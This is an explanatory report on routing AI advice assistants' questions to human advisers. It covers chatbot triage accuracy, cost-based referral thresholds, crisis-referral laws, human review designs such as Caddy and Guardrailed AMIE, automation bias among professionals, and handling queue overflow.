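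Of the chatbots' 415 responses to emergencies, 23 (5.5%) under-triaged the case. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because all the responses were to the same 28 emergencies. The rate was 8.1% for vignettes that at least three quarters of the clinicians rated as emergencies.

The other 763 of the 786 wrong levels, or 97.1%, were too urgent. The chatbots chose the right level for 94% of emergencies but only 20% of the cases that needed assessment within a week. This is almost the reverse of the ChatGPT Health result, where accuracy was best at the middle levels of urgency. The conditions, products and prompts all differed, so an operator shouldn't assume that either pattern will apply to its own system.

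The chatbots also rated their confidence, and 95.6% of the 1,665 available ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. An operator that referred only low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of those emergencies.

The chatbots' explanations suggest that they rated these cases as less urgent because there was no active suicidal intent or violence, although they often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves. A danger rule that lists only the best-known signs would miss similar cases, so it also needs to include signs such as severe confusion or an inability to eat, drink or stay safe.

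Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots were fairly good at ranking cases by urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Redrawing those lines for each chatbot improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies, even when another model had rewritten the patients' messages. But the vignettes were the same, so an operator would have to test new lines on new cases. The chatbots received one complete message for each case, so the study did not test whether they would ask for missing facts. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant.

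### Cases that unfold over a conversation

A user's next sentence can change how urgent a question is. Someone who feels dizzy may have skipped lunch or may be having a stroke. In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested whether models choose the right action as they receive more facts about a case. They rebuilt 500 cases from medical conversations and patients' questions, and revealed the facts in up to three steps. At each step the right action was to ask for information, advise self-care, or recommend either non-urgent or urgent care.

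The researchers tested 11 models on 269 steps from 123 cases. When the right action was to ask a question, the models did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment before finding out whether the patient needed one.

On the public part of the test, the models given the instruction chose the right action at 58% of all steps, and in 74% of cases once the patient had revealed everything. They were right at every step in only 35% of cases. OpenAI's argument that more information helps is therefore plausible, but a conversation will improve triage only if the model asks for the information or the patient volunteers it.

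Many responses mixed several actions. When asked about dizziness, ChatGPT told the user to sit down and drink water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and only then asked what the dizziness felt like. The advice is medically reasonable, but a dizzy person has to read all of it to find out what to do next. If a tenant writes "my landlord wants me out", the housing assistant should first ask one short question, such as whether the tenant can still get into the home.

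Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both to help build the cases and to classify the answers, and two human reviewers agreed with its classifications 95% and 85% of the time. A length limit may also have cut off the main recommendation in up to 9% of the answers. The finding about missing questions is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the ranking of individual models may be unreliable.

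### The price of over-referral

An assistant that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss an emergency, but it would fill waiting rooms and its users would learn to ignore it. Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes, and research on alert fatigue, in which clinicians override warnings because so many are unnecessary.

The consequences of over-referral vary. The ChatGPT Health patients who could have stayed at home were mostly sent to an unnecessary appointment, but 22% of the responses to patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours sent them to the emergency department. CARE-Bench shows that models differ in how they balance the two kinds of error. The table gives its results with the short instruction. "Needless care" means recommending professional care when the right action was to ask or to advise self-care.

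| Model | Urgent steps missed | False urgent advice | Needless care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 51 | 16.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 51 | 8.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 of 51 | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 19 of 51 | 6.0% | 14.6% |

GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent steps of these four models but gave the most false alarms. Missing fewer urgent steps did not always mean giving more false alarms, since Claude Opus missed fewer than Claude Haiku at the same false alarm rate. But there were only 51 urgent steps, so a difference of a few could be due to chance.

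The housing operator can weigh the two errors the same way it chose its confidence threshold. Suppose ten of the 1,000 daily questions are urgent and the danger rule has three possible settings.

| Setting | Urgent questions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8 | 20 |
| Medium | 9 | 99 |
| Broad | 10 | 297 |

Moving from the narrow setting to the medium one catches one more urgent question but adds 79 false alarms, which cost £1,580 at £20 each. Moving from medium to broad catches the last urgent question and costs another £3,960. If missing an urgent question costs £3,000 on average, the medium setting is best, even though only one in 12 of the questions it flags is urgent.

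This calculation leaves out the delay that false alarms cause for urgent cases in the same queue. Each false alarm does more harm as the queue grows. An adviser who spends five minutes on each flagged question would need nine hours a day with the medium setting and almost 26 with the broad one. The operator can reduce this burden by asking one clarifying question before alerting an adviser, as long as it still refers users who don't reply. Showing a crisis number adds almost no burden, so the setting for that can be much broader.

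### Legal duties to refer users in crisis

Some US states legally require operators of companion chatbots to refer users at risk of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. Operators must publish the protocol, and users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A New York law, in force since 5 November 2025, likewise requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect such statements and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

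In both states the duty depends on what the user expresses, so a high confidence score does not excuse an operator from making the referral. Both laws are aimed at chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, and California exempts bots used only for customer service. The housing assistant would probably fall outside both laws, but it is less clear whether a general-purpose chatbot would. However, people facing eviction sometimes mention suicide, so an operator has good reason to apply the same rule even where the law does not require it.

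From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count won't include referrals that should have been issued but weren't. In the ChatGPT Health test, an operator would have reported 41 referrals and left out the 183 responses that showed no banner even though the patient described suicidal thoughts. Neither state requires the operator to connect the user to a person or to find out whether anyone answered the call.

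## What happens after the hand-off to a human

When the housing assistant refers a tenant's question to a human, the tenant still has no answer. She will get a good one only if the question reaches someone who knows housing law, has time to think, and doesn't simply accept what the assistant drafted.

### Three designs for referral

An adviser can answer the tenant's question without seeing the assistant's draft. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a service. ASHABot, a WhatsApp assistant for community health workers in India, sends the questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

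An adviser can also approve a draft. At the telehealth company Alan, a doctor has to rate every reply from the chat assistant Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit the reply or take over the conversation.

The cheapest design is signposting, in which the assistant tells the tenant to consult someone but leaves her to find that person. The operator usually doesn't learn whether she consulted anyone.

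Suppose the housing operator picks a threshold between 0.92 and 0.95, at which the assistant answers 800 of its 1,000 daily questions and gets 16 wrong. It refers the other 200, and its draft answers to 64 of those are wrong. The table is based on three assumptions: advisers who answer from scratch are wrong 3% of the time; advisers who approve drafts let through a quarter of the wrong ones but make no other errors; and half of the signposted tenants find an adviser, who answers from scratch.

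| Design | Wrong from the assistant | Wrong from advisers | Total wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering afresh | 16 | 6 | 22 | 0 |
| Approving drafts | 16 | 16 | 32 | 0 |
| Signposting | 16 | 3 | 19 | 100 |

Advisers who approve drafts would have to catch 58 of the 64 wrong drafts, or 91%, to do as well as advisers who start from scratch. An operator that counted only errors would rank signposting first, but signposting produces the fewest wrong answers only because 100 tenants get no answer.

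The comparison depends heavily on how accurate the advisers are. If they got 8% of questions wrong when working from scratch, both designs would leave 32 wrong answers a day. Above 8%, approving drafts would leave fewer wrong answers than working from scratch, provided less knowledgeable advisers could still catch three quarters of the wrong drafts, which is doubtful.

### Caddy at Citizens Advice

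Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, has tested the approval design in practice. Its trainee advisers used to message a supervisor when a case was too hard, but the supervisors could not keep up as demand grew. The group covering Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built an assistant called Caddy to take over the research, and later developed it with the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI).

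Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how advisers use Caddy, an AI tool. An adviser helping a client types a question. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's guidance, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any comments, and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Under the original rule in *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the draft only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees only the supervisor's comments. The adviser then explains the answer to the client, who never deals with Caddy directly.

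i.AI and Citizens Advice ran a randomised trial in six local offices. According to *Caddy*, a government summary of the results, 80% of the responses were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and a checked response came back in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as the others to report confidence in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to say they had resolved the client's issue. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* puts the number of calls at over 1,000.

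Accounts of the time saved differ. Stanford Law School says response times fell from ten minutes to four, while Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) reports that average call length fell from eight minutes to four. These may be different measurements. Either would be a substantial saving for an overloaded service.

The 80% that Stanford Law School calls an accuracy rate is the share of drafts that supervisors approved, which makes it harder to interpret. If supervisors let through a quarter of the wrong drafts, as in the housing example, and rejected no correct ones, then about 27 of every 100 drafts were wrong, including about seven of the 80 they approved. Accuracy could also be higher than 80%, since supervisors may have revised correct drafts to make them clearer.

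The reported results don't include an independent check of the approved answers or show whether clients got the benefit or kept the home they needed advice about. Advisers judged for themselves whether they had resolved an issue. Their greater confidence is welcome if the answers were right, but an adviser who confidently passes on a wrong answer may do more harm than one who hesitates.

Supervisors also remained a bottleneck with Caddy, because they still had to check every draft. Some advisers asked to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases, and Citizens Advice began exploring this for experienced staff. It also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without review. In SCVO's *Building Caddy*, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice defended the supervisor's check as "a crucial safeguard" but expected to automate the answers that were consistently correct.

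By 2026 the rule had loosened. i.AI's *Building better frontline services* describes Caddy as routing responses for human checks "when needed". More than 40 offices use it, and 90% of advisers approve of it. The description omits what triggers a check. This matters because a service that checks only some drafts has in effect set a threshold, so it needs the same random audits of unchecked answers as the housing assistant. Clients still get Caddy's answers through an adviser, but the adviser asked because they didn't know the answer, so they may not notice an error.

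Reviewers can approve a draft more easily when they already know what it should contain. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes a tool that drafts letters summarising the advice a client has received. In two pilots with over 500 letters, more than 45% needed no changes and another 47% needed only minimal edits. An adviser can check such a letter against a conversation they remember, whereas a supervisor reading one of Caddy's drafts has to know the rule or look it up.

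### Professionals shown wrong advice

The assumption that advisers approve a quarter of wrong drafts is invented, and experiments suggest the real share may be higher. In the experiment closest to housing advice, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food benefit. The 31 caseworkers without help answered 49% correctly. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

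Caseworkers scored much higher with good suggestions, reaching 76% when the chatbot was at least 96% accurate. Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of wrong suggestions on 35 questions where at least some participants had received one. Caseworkers without help got 38% of these right, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, accuracy fell from 75% to 30%, so many caseworkers gave up answers they would probably have reached alone.

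They also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. This led them to ignore correct suggestions as well, and even with a chatbot that was always right, they scored only 65% on the hard questions. Suggestions didn't save time either. The median time per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

The questions were deliberately difficult and the caseworkers had agreed not to look anything up, so 49% is not an estimate of their everyday accuracy. Still, it makes a 3% error rate look optimistic for topics outside an adviser's usual work. In Britain, only 27% of advisers surveyed in 2025 had a qualification specific to advice, according to Legal Futures' *Advice agencies call for national strategies to tackle "workforce crisis"*, though many have long experience instead.

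Doctors can also be misled by faulty AI advice, even after training in how to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points per case.

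Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive to experts as well as to lay readers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong and the physicians had been right, those who thought a source supported the AI's answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to agree with the AI may have judged the sources more generously. Still, the housing assistant would show an adviser the same kind of citation, to a page that supports the answer but does not apply.

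In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The rate among wrong suggestions must be higher, because the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

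An assistant's tone can also affect how often people accept its wrong answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found that Indian community health workers accepted more than half of a chatbot's wrong answers, and 90% of the wrong answers from a version with a friendly tone.

One remedy is to show reviewers the evidence without the AI's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on fact-checking, using only items on which the AI had low confidence, the kind an advice system would refer to a human. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, seeing its evidence raised reviewers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no measurable harm. The housing operator could show advisers the retrieved passages, with the jurisdiction of each, and hide the draft.

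Warnings also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians used advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light would fail, though, whenever the rating models made the same error.

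Asking the professional to answer before seeing the AI's opinion is less clearly helpful. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement reliably beat the AI alone.

### Guardrailed AMIE

An AI system can also gather the facts and leave the advice to a professional. Vedadi and colleagues, all but one of them then at Google, adapted an earlier diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, to work this way. Their system, Guardrailed AMIE, interviews the patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A separate program checks every reply for individual medical advice and rewrites it up to three times if it finds any. After the interview, the system writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to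 the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested the AI system on 60 scenarios played by actors. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who or what had done each interview.

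Guardrailed AMIE avoided individual advice in 90% of its consultations, about as often as the nurses and assistants (92%) and more often than the early-career physicians (72%). It covered 64% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists, while the human groups covered 40% to 52%. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurses and assistants. The comparison probably overstates the system's advantage, since the human groups had no training in this unusual way of working.

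Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But their edits improved diagnostic quality in only four of the 60 scenarios and lowered it in 13. Independent raters also judged that the physician had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Some edits may have been better than rated, because the physicians often added safety advice or urgent next steps that the scoring did not fully capture.

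The physician makes the decision, but this is still the approval design because the proposed diagnosis is on the screen from the start. The interview can also introduce errors. In one case, the note omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer would have had to read the transcript to notice the omission.

The interview is the more useful half of the design for the housing assistant. Before referring a question, the assistant could ask where the tenant lives, when she reported the fault and whether she has a court date. An adviser could then answer from scratch with all the facts on the screen, including the location, whose absence led to the wrong deadline.

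### Learning to defer

A threshold treats all referred questions as equally easy for the adviser. The cost rule for setting it used one average error rate for advisers, although an adviser may know repairs thoroughly and be unsure about benefits. Researchers call the alternative learning to defer. It estimates for each question both the assistant's chance of being right, *p*ₐ, and the adviser's, *p*ₕ. With *p*ₕ in place of the average, the cost rule becomes:

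answer if *p*ₐ > *p*ₕ − *R*/*W*

If referrals cost nothing, the question goes to whichever of the assistant and the adviser is more likely to be right. With the earlier costs of £20 for a referral and £400 for an error, *R*/*W* is 0.05. Suppose the assistant has an 85% chance of being right about an obscure benefit rule and the adviser has an 80% chance. The assistant should answer, even though 85% is below a threshold of 0.92. If the assistant has a 93% chance of getting a filing deadline right and the adviser has a 99.5% chance, the assistant should refer the question, even though 93% is above the threshold.

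To estimate *p*ₕ, the operator needs records of past questions that include the assistant's score, the adviser's answer and the correct answer. CoDoC, a medical system that Google researchers published in 2023, uses such records to find the ranges of the AI's score where clinicians do better than the AI, and sends them only those cases. In a test on past British breast scans, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66% compared with the usual reading by two people.

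*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied the idea to grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model at recognising early scarring, so dividing the cases between them reduced the number of assessments radiologists made by 74% to 92%. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) cites methods that also control how much work each expert receives and allow for fatigue.

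The estimate of *p*ₕ holds only if advisers work the same way they did when the records were made. If they answered from scratch then and the operator later starts showing them the AI's drafts, automation bias can make them less accurate on the questions the system refers.

### When the queue overflows

Handling 200 referrals a day at six minutes each takes 20 staff hours. Three advisers who each spend seven hours on referrals can handle 210, but the standard formula for a shared queue gives an average wait of about 38 minutes, because tenants ask at irregular intervals and the advisers have little spare time. If the assistant collected the missing facts beforehand and that shortened each referral to five minutes, the average wait would fall to about five minutes.

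If one adviser is ill for a week, the other two can answer 140 questions a day, so the backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 300 by Friday. When the third adviser returns, the team can answer only ten extra questions a day and needs 30 working days to clear the backlog. If ten of the waiting tenants ask again each day and the advisers treat these as new questions, the backlog never shrinks.

This happened on a large scale in Missouri, where people applying for SNAP had to complete an interview, usually through a call centre. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) analyses the resulting court case, *Holmes v. Knodell*. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and some people rang ten to twenty times without getting through. Nearly half of all denials were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, rather than ineligibility. The judge ruled that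 the state had violated the applicants' right to due process.

Daw and colleagues point out that a common staffing formula gives too low a number because it counts callers who hang up as gone for good, when applicants who need food assistance call again. According to their model, which includes repeat calls, an agency could reach the same waiting time with fewer new staff if it also shortened calls or made people renew less often. A referral rule for advice should also allow for repeat questions, since a tenant facing eviction won't give up after one attempt.

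The housing operator has to decide what happens to the 60 tenants whom its two advisers can't reach. Sending them the withheld drafts would be a poor choice, because 32% of the referred drafts are wrong. About 19 more tenants a day would get a wrong answer, bringing the total to 39, including the advisers' own errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 for the week would be slightly better. The assistant would then refer only 80 questions and get 34 wrong, and the advisers would get about two wrong, for a total of about 36. A threshold that referred exactly 140 would be better still, because the advisers would spend all their time on the least certain drafts.

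*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that automates this kind of adjustment by weighing the model's confidence level on each question against the state of the expert queue. The reliability of each confidence level is unknown at first, and the only evidence comes from experts' answers to the questions the algorithm refers. The algorithm therefore uses a cautiously low estimate of that reliability and updates it as the answers arrive. Saketos and colleagues prove that the total extra loss, compared with a system that knew the reliability from the start, grows at worst with the square root of the number of questions. With four times as many questions, the upper limit on the extra loss per question is half as large. Their proof treats the expert's answer as the truth, so an expert who approves wrong drafts would cause the algorithm to overestimate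 the model's reliability.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. The Article explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

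These duties start with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest, and the housing assistant is probably not high-risk. They are still a reasonable but vague standard for its operator. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, no maximum caseload and no share of wrong outputs that an overseer must catch. It generally requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically, so awareness of the problem isn't enough to prevent it.

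An operator can test whether its overseers judge independently by mixing drafts with known errors into their queue. If the housing operator plants five a day, it will have 100 results after 20 working days. If advisers approve 25 of them, their true approval rate for such drafts is probably between 17% and 35%. The software has to intercept any planted draft that an adviser approves, so that no tenant receives it.
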